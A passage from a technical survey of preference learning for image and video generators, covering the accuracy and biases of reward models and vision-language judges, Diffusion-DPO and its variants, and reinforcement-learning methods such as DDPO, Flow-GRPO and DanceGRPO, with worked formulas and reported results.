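| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

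Of the three older scorers, PickScore is clearly the most accurate on Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 on HPDv2. HPSv3 is the most accurate on every test set, but its accuracy falls from 76.9% on its own dataset to 60.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

Most of HPSv3's 17-point drop between HPDv3 and Multimodal RewardBench 2 must come from what it learned on its own data, because the two datasets are about equally hard for judges trained on neither. GPT-5 scores 72.4% on HPDv3 and 70.5% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 76.6% and 75.1%. Harder questions could explain part of a drop from HPDv2, which has many pairs of very unequal quality. A predictor of aesthetic ratings that ignores the prompt gets 76.8% of them right.

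A scorer's own test set resembles its training set because the images come largely from the same generators, the prompts from the same sources, and the choices from the same raters under the same rules. In Pick-a-Pic, for example, Kirstain and colleagues kept the test prompts out of the training set, but a user could appear in both. Hu and colleagues suspect that the age of the images matters most, because several scorers were trained on images from generators of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era and are now used to score much better ones.

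Developers' choices can widen the gap further. Wu and colleagues tuned HPSv2's training settings to maximize accuracy on the HPDv2 test set, so the 83.3% somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. The *ImageReward* team drew its test prompts from the annotators who agreed most closely with the researchers. A scorer's accuracy on its own dataset is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a reward for a new generator.

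### Pairs from the same generator

About 57% of the text-to-image comparisons and others in Hu and colleagues' benchmark involve two outputs of the same model. On images, all five of the best judges did worse on these pairs:

| Judge | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% |
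| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% |

Two images from the same generator are usually similar in style and quality, so the judge has only small differences to compare. When the images come from different generators, the judge can often choose correctly just by favouring the stronger generator's typical look.

Reinforcement learning requires the harder kind of comparison, between outputs from the same generator. For each prompt, the generator produces several rollouts, which are complete outputs to be scored during training. Many methods then compute a group-relative advantage for each rollout by comparing its reward with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

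The drop in accuracy understates the loss of signal. Suppose the better image in a pair gets +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average score is then 0.42 at 71.0% accuracy and 0.18 at 59.1%. Qwen3-VL-32B therefore provides less than half as much useful signal on the pairs that matter for training.

The mistakes seem to be mostly consistent rather than random, so more comparisons would not average most of them out. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine judgments from the same model, accuracy across the benchmark's four tasks rose by about one point for the GPT and Gemini models they tried and not at all for Qwen3-VL.

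Accuracy on the benchmark carries over to at least one practical use, picking the best of several outputs. When seven judges each chose from eight outputs, the more accurate judges' choices scored higher on separate tests, with correlations above 0.8. With GPT-5 choosing, the image generator FLUX rose from 73% to 79% on a test of prompt-following. Training is more demanding than picking an image, because a wrong reward changes the generator itself rather than a single output.

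### A worse image can change the winner

The way to rank a group of images with the least compute is to put them all in one message and ask the judge for the best. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer depends on what else is in the message in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*. For each of 300 prompts from HPDv2, they took the three images that people had ranked highest and added a decoy, which the same judge had already rated at least a point lower than the top two and had rejected against each of them in both orders. Adding such an image should never change the choice among the other three.

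For each prompt, the team tried up to fifty different decoys, one at a time. To control for noise in the judge's choices, they also tried fifty near-identical versions of a single decoy. They then counted the prompts on which the winner changed at least once. Across five open-weight judges, this happened on 34% to 46% of prompts with different decoys and on 9% to 18% with near-identical ones. The difference was 22 to 31 percentage points, depending on the judge. The decoys shifted the choice from one good image to another and almost never won themselves.

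Fifty attempts give a judge many chances to fail, so these figures do not describe a typical request. A single decoy changed the winner about as often as a near-identical copy or a plain grey square. Image order is probably the bigger problem in ordinary use. When the team shuffled groups of eight images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its top choice in 62.5% of groups. In 89% of groups, at least one image's advantage changed sign, so training would have pushed the generator the opposite way on that image.

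Comparing two images at a time avoids the decoys but favors whichever image comes first. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the first image won 62.5% of comparisons. If the earlier rollout always comes first, the first of eight rollouts gets an average reward of 0.625 and the last gets 0.376, whatever the images look like.

Chang and colleagues' remedy, Swap-Pair, presents each pair to the judge in both orders and adds the two log-odds. If an image's true lead is d and being shown first adds b, the two answers are d + b and d − b, which sum to 2d, so the position advantage cancels. Each image's reward is the number of rivals it beats, plus half a point for each tie. To pick a single winner, an extra rule removes any image that loses to a rival that also beats everything the image beats. With this method, the excess from decoys fell to 1.4 points or less for every judge.

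The improvement carried over to training. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same judge and changed only how they queried it. HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, scored the trained model's image above the original model's on 66.4% of prompts when training used Swap-Pair and 55.0% when it used the single-message method. Because HPSv2.1 is an imperfect scorer, a human comparison is stronger evidence. Raters chose the Swap-Pair model's images over the single-message model's in 58.6% of 1,500 judgments.

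### Typical-looking but wrong

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested for a different error, in which a metric prefers a typical image to a correct one. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong image shows a cat, a more typical animal, and gets the branch wrong. The team built 45,400 such pairs covering animals, objects and people, and used two vision-language models to check each image against its own description. The correct and wrong images scored almost the same on automatic measures of visual quality.

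Six annotators judged 900 of the pairs, and the same pairs served to test the scorers:

| Judge or scorer | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |

A scorer that failed to notice the branch would choose at random and get about half the pairs right, so the figures for GPT-5 and ImageReward may reflect poor attention to detail rather than a preference for cats. The test also penalizes ties by counting them as failures. But PickScore and HPSv2 are far below half, and their finely graded scores rarely tie, so they do seem to favour the typical image. This fits Kirstain and colleagues' observation that PickScore sometimes chose the more attractive picture over the more faithful one.

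Roy and colleagues also trained a scorer on 12,000 pairs from their own benchmark. Its accuracy was 91% to 98%, higher than the human majority's, but its choices agreed only weakly with people's after correction for chance (kappa 0.18 to 0.23). Evidently, a scorer can learn the pattern of one test without learning to judge as people do.

### What human and machine labels cost

The *ImageReward* team took two months to label its roughly 137,000 pairs. Wu and colleagues paid their labellers 20 yuan (roughly $3) an hour, while Hu and colleagues paid $85. Hu and colleagues also filtered their data, so they needed about 17,700 judgments to get 3,000 usable pairs across three tasks, or nearly six per pair.

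A machine judge compares images far faster than people do. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a training step with Swap-Pair took 81.2 seconds on one GPU. Generating images and updating the model took 41.8 seconds, and in the remaining 39 the judge compared 224 pairs in both orders. At that rate, it would take about seven hours to compare as many pairs as the whole ImageReward dataset contains. Swap-Pair is a slow way to use a judge, since it needs 56 messages for each group of eight images. Using a single message per group cut the step to 43.6 seconds, but a model trained that way did worse than one trained with Swap-Pair, even with three times as many steps and more total computing time.

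Reinforcement learning needs scores faster than people can supply them. The published settings for Flow-GRPO use 1,152 images per step, so a run of 1,000 steps produces more than a million new images, and each step has to wait for its scores. A reward model provides these scores, and people label the pairs used to train or test it.

People and machine judges also make different kinds of mistakes. People get tired, misread prompts and have their own tastes, but averaging a panel's choices cancels out much of this variation. In HPDv2, one annotator matched another on 78.1% of pairs and matched the panel's average ranking on 85.0%. A scorer trained on many people's choices benefits from the same averaging, which is how HPSv2 can predict those choices better than a single annotator does. A machine judge adds errors that depend on image order, the other images in the message and how typical a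 picture looks. It tends to repeat these errors, and a generator trained against the judge can learn to exploit them.

A few human labels can remove some of these errors. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, swapping the order of two images shifted the judges' preferences by 30 to 35 percentage points. Rubrics that the judges wrote without examples reduced the shift only to 28–32 points, while rubrics derived from human-labelled pairs reduced it to about 10.

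## How does direct preference optimization work when an output's probability cannot be computed?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues devised it for language models, which give every reply an exact probability. Diffusion models don't provide this probability, so Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, replaces it with the network's error in predicting the noise in an image, which is easy to compute.

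### The language-model loss

DPO takes the formula for the ideal trained model under the KL penalty, p_new, and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(p_new(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Every trained model therefore has an implicit reward, the one for which that model would be the ideal solution. Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over all possible outputs, but it is the same for any two outputs for one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. With y_w for the preferred output (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser), the loss is

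−log σ( β [ log(p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)) − log(p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose β = 1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. The bracket is then log 4, or 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance that a rater picks the winner, and the loss is 0.22. Training needs only the pairs, the model and its frozen copy, and it generates no new outputs.

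### From probabilities to denoising errors

To get around the missing image probability, Diffusion-DPO works with whole paths from noise to image. Lai and colleagues set out the derivation. Both models start from the same random noise, so the log-ratio of a path's probabilities is a sum over its T denoising steps:

log(p(path) / p_ref(path)) = Σ_t log( p(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) ).

Each term compares two Gaussian distributions and is easy to compute. But the dataset contains finished images without their paths. The exact loss would average the log-ratio over every path the model could have taken to each image, and there is no practical way to sample those paths. Even if the paths were available, training would have to backpropagate through hundreds of steps for both images.

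Diffusion-DPO applies Jensen's inequality twice to reduce the computation. Because −log σ is convex, the average of the loss over paths is at least as large as the loss of the average over paths. Diffusion-DPO minimizes the average loss, which is therefore an upper bound on the original loss. It then applies the same inequality to the steps, replacing their sum with the term for one randomly chosen step, multiplied by T.

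That step still has to come from a path that ends in the given image. Diffusion-DPO approximates it by adding noise to the finished image, exactly as in ordinary diffusion training. The log-ratios then reduce to differences between squared errors. Write

E_θ(w) = ‖ε_w − ε_θ(x_t,w , t)‖²

for the trained model's error on the winner, and E_ref(w), E_θ(l) and E_ref(l) for the other three combinations. The final loss, averaged over pairs, times and noise, is

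−log σ( β [ (E_ref(w) − E_θ(w)) − (E_ref(l) − E_θ(l)) ] ).

Here ε_w is the noise added to the winner, x_t,w is the noisy winner at time t, and ε_θ is the trained model's prediction of that noise. ε_ref is the reference model's prediction from the same noisy image, and both models also receive the prompt. The β in this formula absorbs T and a weight that depends on the noise level, so it is much larger than in language models. For a flow-matching model, the errors are in the predicted velocity. The quantity inside σ is the margin, which grows when the model improves more on the winner than on the loser.

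The bound is loose when the step log-ratios vary a lot. Suppose there are two steps, β is 1 before any rescaling, and the log-ratios favour the winner by 3 at one step and the loser by 3 at the other. They cancel over the whole path, so the exact loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. The single-step version multiplies each log-ratio by the number of steps, so it averages −log σ(6) and −log σ(−6), which gives 3.00. Adding noise to the finished image introduces another error, because the result matches the model's own paths only if the model reverses the noising process perfectly. With that substitution, the training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the exact loss.

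### How the loss can fall while the model gets worse

Take β = 500 and suppose the reference model's error is 0.100 on both images.

| | Winner's error | Loser's error | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Winner improves, loser worsens | 0.098 | 0.103 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Both worsen | 0.110 | 0.120 | 5 | 0.007 |

The last row has the lowest loss, even though the model has become worse at denoising the image that people preferred. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so becoming much worse at denoising the rejected image can lower it as much as becoming better at denoising the preferred one.

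In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the standard loss and found that the errors on winners and losers both tended to rise while the margin kept growing. They attribute this to the two images sharing one network. If the same weights matter for both, a change that raises the loser's error can raise the winner's too.

For example, suppose the gradient of the winner's error is (1, 0) and the gradient of the loser's error is (2, 1). A training step subtracts the winner's gradient and adds the loser's, so the weights move in the direction (1, 1), which increases the winner's error. If the step adds only half of the loser's gradient, the weights move in the direction (0, 0.5). The winner's error then stays the same, to a first approximation, while the loser's still rises.

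Fu and colleagues' safeguard chooses this fraction at every step. With g_w and g_l as the two gradients, it multiplies the loser's by

λ = (1 − μ) ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l),

where μ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. No limit is necessary when g_w · g_l is zero or negative. Gradients over all the weights would take too much computation, so the method uses gradients with respect to the network's output and relies on μ to cover the difference. The guarantee that the winner's error won't rise therefore holds only approximately, even for small steps.

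Language models have the same problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both the winning and losing replies towards zero. *DenseDPO* (2025) warns that in video training, the loser's term in the loss can dominate until the model unlearns real data.

### The original experiment and a simpler baseline

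Wallace and colleagues released versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, an enlarged version of Kirstain and colleagues' dataset. Excluding ties, Pick-a-Pic v2 has 851,293 image pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, which introduces a variant called DMPO. The images came from a test version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

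*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) later compared the released preference-trained SDXL model with the original on 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts. The trained model scored higher on 71.7% of the prompts under PickScore and on 67.9% under HPSv3.

The DMPO team also compared Diffusion-DPO with a much simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone. These are average scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100:

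| Training method | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.66 | −0.15 | 22.03 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 21.24 | 0.50 | 22.24 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.06 | 0.08 | 22.56 | 0.76 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 21.20 | 0.53 | – | – |
| DMPO | 21.65 | 0.54 | 22.64 | 0.86 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning on winners beat Diffusion-DPO on all five automatic scorers and all three sets of prompts. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO did better in all of those comparisons. The quality of the dataset's images probably explains the reversal. Jiang and colleagues note that these images are generally better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own, so that model gains a lot by copying them. SDXL has less to gain from copying them and more from learning how winners differ from losers.

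### Variants that change what the model learns

Diffusion-KTO needs only a separate rating of each image, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so an app can collect the data without showing users two images at once. Training raises the implicit reward of liked images and lowers that of disliked ones, using a curve that represents human utility. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people value gains and losses. In the table, though, Diffusion-KTO scores about the same as fine-tuning on winners, so it is unclear whether the more elaborate loss helps.

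DMPO keeps the pairs and changes how training measures the distance to the ideal model. Its authors show that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimizes the KL divergence from the ideal model to the trained one. This charges the trained model heavily for giving low probability to anything the ideal model favours, so a network that can't match the ideal exactly spreads itself over everything. DMPO reverses the direction and charges for producing things the ideal model rarely produces. With u as the margin, its loss is

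σ(u) log( σ(u) / (1 − α) ) + σ(−u) log( σ(−u) / α ),

where α is a small constant. The loss is lowest at u = log((1 − α) / α), or about 4.6 for α = 0.01, whereas the loss of Diffusion-DPO keeps falling as the margin grows. DMPO still uses only the margin, however. In the earlier example its loss is 0.09 when the winner improves and less than 0.001 when both images get worse, so it does not remove that problem.

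In a two-dimensional test, 60% of the preferred points formed one cluster and 40% another. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. DMPO's samples are therefore more typical, but they underrepresent the preferences in the smaller cluster.

DMPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO also shrinks on stronger generators. Its ImageReward lead is 0.47 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.10 for SDXL and 0.02 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The team trained both versions for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but used the released Diffusion-DPO models for the other two comparisons, so differences in tuning may account for some of the larger gaps.

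Other variants try to get more information from each label. A recorded choice doesn't show how much better the winner was, so *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) estimates this from the general ability of the two generators that made the images. The choice also doesn't show which part of the image mattered. For the prompt "a robot with black visor and number 42 on its chest", one image may win because its digits are legible, yet Diffusion-DPO applies the label equally to the background, the pose and every denoising step.

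*ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the places and steps where the reference model's errors on the two images differ most, and to regions that correspond to words in the prompt. In a blind study on SDXL, raters preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons.

### Preferences that no single score can represent

Suppose three raters rank images A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best when all three images have the same score.

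*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) aims for a high win rate instead of a high score. Its method, Diff.-NPO, looks for a Nash equilibrium, a generator that no other generator can beat more than half the time, with a KL penalty on both generators. (Diffusion-NPO is a different method, which trains on negative preferences.) In the example, a generator that always produced A would lose by two votes to one against a generator that always produced C. A generator that produced each image a third of the time would tie with any rival.

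The training loop is close to Diffusion-DPO with fresh images. The current generator makes eight images per prompt, and five automatic scorers rank them. The image with the best average rank becomes the winner, and the one with the worst becomes the loser. The loss is the same as in Diffusion-DPO, except that the reference model's errors are replaced by a weighted average of the errors of the reference model and the previous version of the generator, with equal weights working best.

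On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diff.-NPO had a higher average win rate against the original generator than online Diffusion-DPO did, by 78.5% to 74.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 77.7% to 74.2% on SDXL. But these experiments don't test the argument for abandoning scores, because an average rank puts the eight images in a single order, so the training pairs for a group can't contain a cycle. The improvement more likely comes from the moving reference. The same five scorers also judged the results, without human raters.

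### Combining human and machine labels

Human labels are expensive, and machine labels have consistent biases. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a small number of human labels to correct a larger number of machine labels. They took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, kept the human labels on 1,250 and had the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL label the other 3,750. The model's labels matched the human ones on about 83% of pairs.

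The loss treats each label as the answer to a yes-or-no question and has two parts:

average over all pairs of L(machine label) + average over human-labelled pairs of [ L(human label) − L(machine label) ],

where L is the Diffusion-DPO loss under the given label. The bracket measures how much the machine's mistakes distort the loss on pairs where the right answer is available. If those pairs are a random sample, adding the bracket cancels the distortion on average, however bad the machine labels are. The correction makes each human label count for more. In the team's training setup, if the machine wrongly rejected an image that a person chose, the target for that image changes from 0 to 2, overshooting the usual target of 1.

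About 20 raters compared some 800 pairs of images for each match-up, without knowing which model had made which. The figures are the share of votes for the first model, excluding ties, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Question | Debiased vs. simple mixing of labels | All 5,000 human labels vs. debiased | All 5,000 human labels vs. simple mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 57.3% (53.7–60.8) | 53.7% (49.4–57.8) | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |
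| General preference | 54.1% (50.4–57.7) | 54.0% (50.1–57.9) | 56.3% (51.5–60.9) |
| Prompt following | 53.4% (49.0–57.8) | 51.0% (44.3–57.5) | 58.6% (53.0–63.7) |

The correction clearly helped visual quality and probably helped general preference. In the comparison with the model that had four times as many human labels, the intervals for visual quality and prompt following include 50% but extend to nearly 58%, so they don't show that the two models are equally good. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the intervals treat every vote as independent and there were only about 20 raters.

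The only evidence on whether adding the machine labels helped comes from automatic scores. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore was 21.76 with the 1,250 human labels alone, 21.71 with simple mixing and 21.91 with the correction. Raters did not compare the debiased model with one trained on the human labels alone.

### Old images or new ones?

All the offline methods learn from images that other generators made, often years earlier. The loss changes how well the model denoises those images, whether or not the model would ever produce anything like them. Training too long on a fixed set of pairs can also make the model worse. Jiang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points in eight clusters, half of them labelled good. Even in this simple setting, Diffusion-DPO missed the ideal result, and with longer training it overfitted and collapsed onto part of the data.

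Their remedy is to stop early and exaggerate the effect when generating images, much as classifier-free guidance does with the prompt:

prediction = reference prediction + w × (trained prediction − reference prediction).

On SDXL, this raised the win rate over the original model from 71.7% to 78.8%, as measured by PickScore. It also doubles the computation for each image, unless a single model is then trained to imitate the combination.

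Evidence on whether more old data helps is mixed. Pham and colleagues found that results got worse as they expanded the training set from 5,000 pairs towards 100,000, even though all the pairs had human labels. But they had ranked the pairs by PickScore and also used PickScore to judge the results, which favours the top-ranked pairs. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that Diffusion-DPO did better on all six automatic scorers when trained on the full HPDv3 dataset than on a high-quality subset.

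The alternative is online training, in which the current model keeps generating new images for comparison. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several language-model studies in which this often worked better than a fixed dataset. For images, two papers that tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts allow a rough comparison. Offline Diffusion-DPO gained 0.40 on PickScore and 0.22 on ImageReward in the DMPO paper, while the online version gained 0.58 and 0.64 in the Diff.-NPO paper. However, the online version's training pairs were chosen partly using PickScore and ImageReward, so its higher scores are weak evidence that people would like its images more.

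The online experiments also reverse the earlier result for fine-tuning on winners. The training images were rough because the team generated them in only 10 denoising steps to save time. Fine-tuning SDXL on the best of them produced a model that lost most comparisons with the original, with an average win rate of 43%. Diffusion-DPO reached 74% with images generated the same way. Fine-tuning on winners teaches the model their flaws too, but Diffusion-DPO compares each winner with a loser that has the same flaws, so they largely cancel out.

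Generating new images takes time. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, an online method scored slightly lower than theirs on PickScore (21.85 against 21.91) and took more than twice as long to train. New images also need labels faster than people can provide them, so online DPO usually relies on an automatic scorer, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

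## How can reinforcement learning treat denoising as a series of actions?

Online DPO uses its automatic scorer only to pick a winner and a loser. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, but its usual formula requires the probability of the finished image, which is unavailable. DDPO (Black et al., 2023) and DPOK (Fan et al., 2023) avoid needing that probability by treating each denoising step as a separate action.

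### Denoising as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a sequence of states and actions that earn rewards. In DDPO and DPOK, the state is the prompt c, the step number t and the noisy sample x_t. The action is the next, slightly cleaner sample, x_{t−1}. The reward is zero at every step until the last, when the scorer rates the finished image x_0. (Here t counts steps, from T at pure noise down to 0.)

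With a random sampler, each action is a draw from a Gaussian whose center μ_θ comes from the network's prediction and whose spread σ_t is fixed in advance. The log-probability of a step is therefore

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant.

The program can save both samples as it generates the image, so it can compute this log-probability. For example, if the center for one pixel is 0.50, the spread is 0.1 and the sampler draws 0.60, the log-probability is −0.50 plus the constant. If an update moves the center to 0.52, the log-probability rises to −0.32 plus the same constant, and the same draw becomes exp(0.18), or about 1.2, times as likely as before.

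Training doesn't need the probability of the finished image. Every path ends in exactly one image, so the average reward over images equals the average reward over paths. The log-probability of a path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, plus a term for the starting noise that doesn't depend on the network. This gives the policy gradient:

gradient of average reward = average over sampled paths of [ r(x_0, c) × Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ].

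The generator makes some images, and the scorer rates them. The update then moves the center of each denoising step towards the sample the generator drew at that step, in proportion to the reward. No gradient passes through the scorer, so the reward can be anything a program can compute.

Strictly, this formula allows only one update per batch of images, because after that the images come from an outdated model. A second version of DDPO multiplies each step's term by the ratio of the step's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that made the image. This allows several updates per batch, provided the two models stay close. The second version worked slightly better.

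DPOK adds a KL penalty. Ideally the penalty would compare the two models' probabilities for finished images, but these are not available. Fan and colleagues prove that the sum of the KL divergences at the individual steps is an upper bound on the divergence for finished images, so they penalize that sum instead. For two Gaussians with the same spread σ_t, the divergence is the squared distance between their centers divided by 2σ_t², which is 0.02 for the pixel above. The bound can be loose because two models may produce the same images through different denoising steps, in which case DPOK penalizes a difference that users would not see.

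### The first experiments

Black and colleagues tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three rewards: one for small files, one for large files and one for high scores from an aesthetics predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. They compared it with repeated rounds of the reward-weighted fine-tuning that Lee and colleagues had used. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks.

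The generator met these goals in ways nobody had specified. It made files smaller by removing backgrounds and smoothing what was left, and larger by adding fine noise and sharp edges. To raise the aesthetic score, it switched from realistic pictures to artistic drawings, which fits the predictor's training data, where most of the top-rated images were artworks.

A fourth experiment used no new human labels. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as washing dishes. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. After training, the images matched the prompts much better, and the improvement carried over to new animals and new activities, such as "taking an exam". The original model had never succeeded on "a dolphin riding a bike". If every attempt at a prompt fails, the scores don't show how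 to improve, so the model's progress on that prompt must have come from training on other prompts.

Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although the reward didn't specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest this may be because animals doing chores appear mostly in illustrations in the original training data, or because LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily.

These tests were small, with at most 398 prompts, all about animals. *DanceGRPO* later described both 2023 methods as unstable on larger sets of prompts.

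### Adding randomness to flow-matching models

The standard flow-matching sampler is deterministic, so its steps have no Gaussian probability to compute, and the generator can try alternatives only by changing the starting noise. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues dealt with both problems by making every step random without changing the overall distribution of images.

With t running from 1 to 0 again, an ordinary step of size h computes x_{t−h} = x_t − h v, where v is the predicted velocity. Flow-GRPO computes

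x_{t−h} = x_t − h [ v + (σ_t² / 2t) (x_t + (1 − t) v) ] + σ_t √h z,

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its strength. The expression x_t + (1 − t) v has a simple meaning. Since x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε and v = ε − x_0, it equals ε, the network's estimate of the noise in the sample. The new sampler removes a little extra of the old noise and adds new noise to make up for it.

If a pixel has value 0.8 and noise −0.4, then halfway through denoising, at t = 0.5, their mix is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. An ordinary step of 0.1 moves the pixel to exactly 0.32. With σ_t = 0.7, Flow-GRPO instead draws the new value from a Gaussian with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.22. This randomness leaves the distribution of finished images unchanged only if the steps are infinitely small and the predicted velocities are perfect, so in practice the distribution shifts somewhat.

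Each step now has a Gaussian probability, as in DDPO. The KL penalty at a step also becomes simple, since it is a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the trained and reference models predict:

KL = (h / 2) × (σ_t (1 − t) / (2t) + 1/σ_t)² × ‖v_θ − v_ref‖².

With very little noise, the images for a prompt were too similar and the reward rose slowly. Too much noise lowered image quality so far that the rewards were zero and training failed.

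Liu and colleagues also found that the images generated during training can be rough. Generating them in 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times as fast and didn't lower the final reward. The trained model still uses 40 steps when it generates images for users.

### Comparing each image with its group

With the plain policy gradient, an image that scores 0.2 gets a push in its favor as long as the score is positive, even if every other image for the prompt scored higher. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from language models that replaces the raw reward with the group-relative advantage:

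A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose four images for one prompt receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps behind the first two images less likely and those behind the last two more likely. Older methods often trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory.

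For each step of each image, training then maximizes

min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A ) − β × KL,

where ρ is the ratio of the step's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the image. The clip function limits this ratio to a narrow band around 1. If δ is 0.1, a step with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.2 counts as if the ratio were 1.1, and making the step even more likely earns nothing. This keeps one batch of images from moving the generator too far.

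### What Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained separate versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for object composition, lettering and human preference. They tested composition with GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check simple scenes.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval, counting | 50% | 95% |
| GenEval, position | 24% | 99% |
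| GenEval-style prompts with objects not used in training | 64% | 90% |
| Drawing five or six objects after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |
| Correct lettering | 59% | 92% |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 84% on GenEval. Flow-GRPO's overall score slightly overstates its ability, because the detector that scores GenEval also supplied the training reward, and the test prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts. A separate benchmark with very different objects and relations provides a better check. On it, the score for object placement rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the score for number from 0.59 to 0.68, while texture slipped from 0.73 to 0.72. The model had therefore learned something general about counting and layout. The gain in PickScore is weaker evidence that people would prefer the images, because PickScore was also the reward.

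Without the KL penalty, the GenEval result stayed at 95%, but an automatic measure of image quality on general prompts fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the quality score was 4.01, but training took longer. The DanceGRPO team left the penalty out by default because it made little difference to performance in their tests. The two findings may be compatible, because the damage in Liu and colleagues' experiments also hardly appeared in the trained reward.

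DanceGRPO extended the approach to video. The team trained HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, on scores for visual quality and motion quality from a reward model called VideoAlign. They dropped its score for matching the prompt because it was too unstable. Visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03 (56%) and motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85 (181%). These are the same scores the team trained on, and the percentages depend on where the scale's zero is set. The motion score rates how realistic the movement is, not how much there is. Better evidence comes from human artists, who preferred the trained model's videos in a comparison on 200 prompts.

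For video training, the team also had to give every video in a group the same starting noise. When videos for the same prompt started from different noise, training became unstable and the generator exploited the reward. With shared starting noise, the videos in a group differ only because of the random denoising steps, which are the part that training can change.

### When tiny differences count as much as large ones

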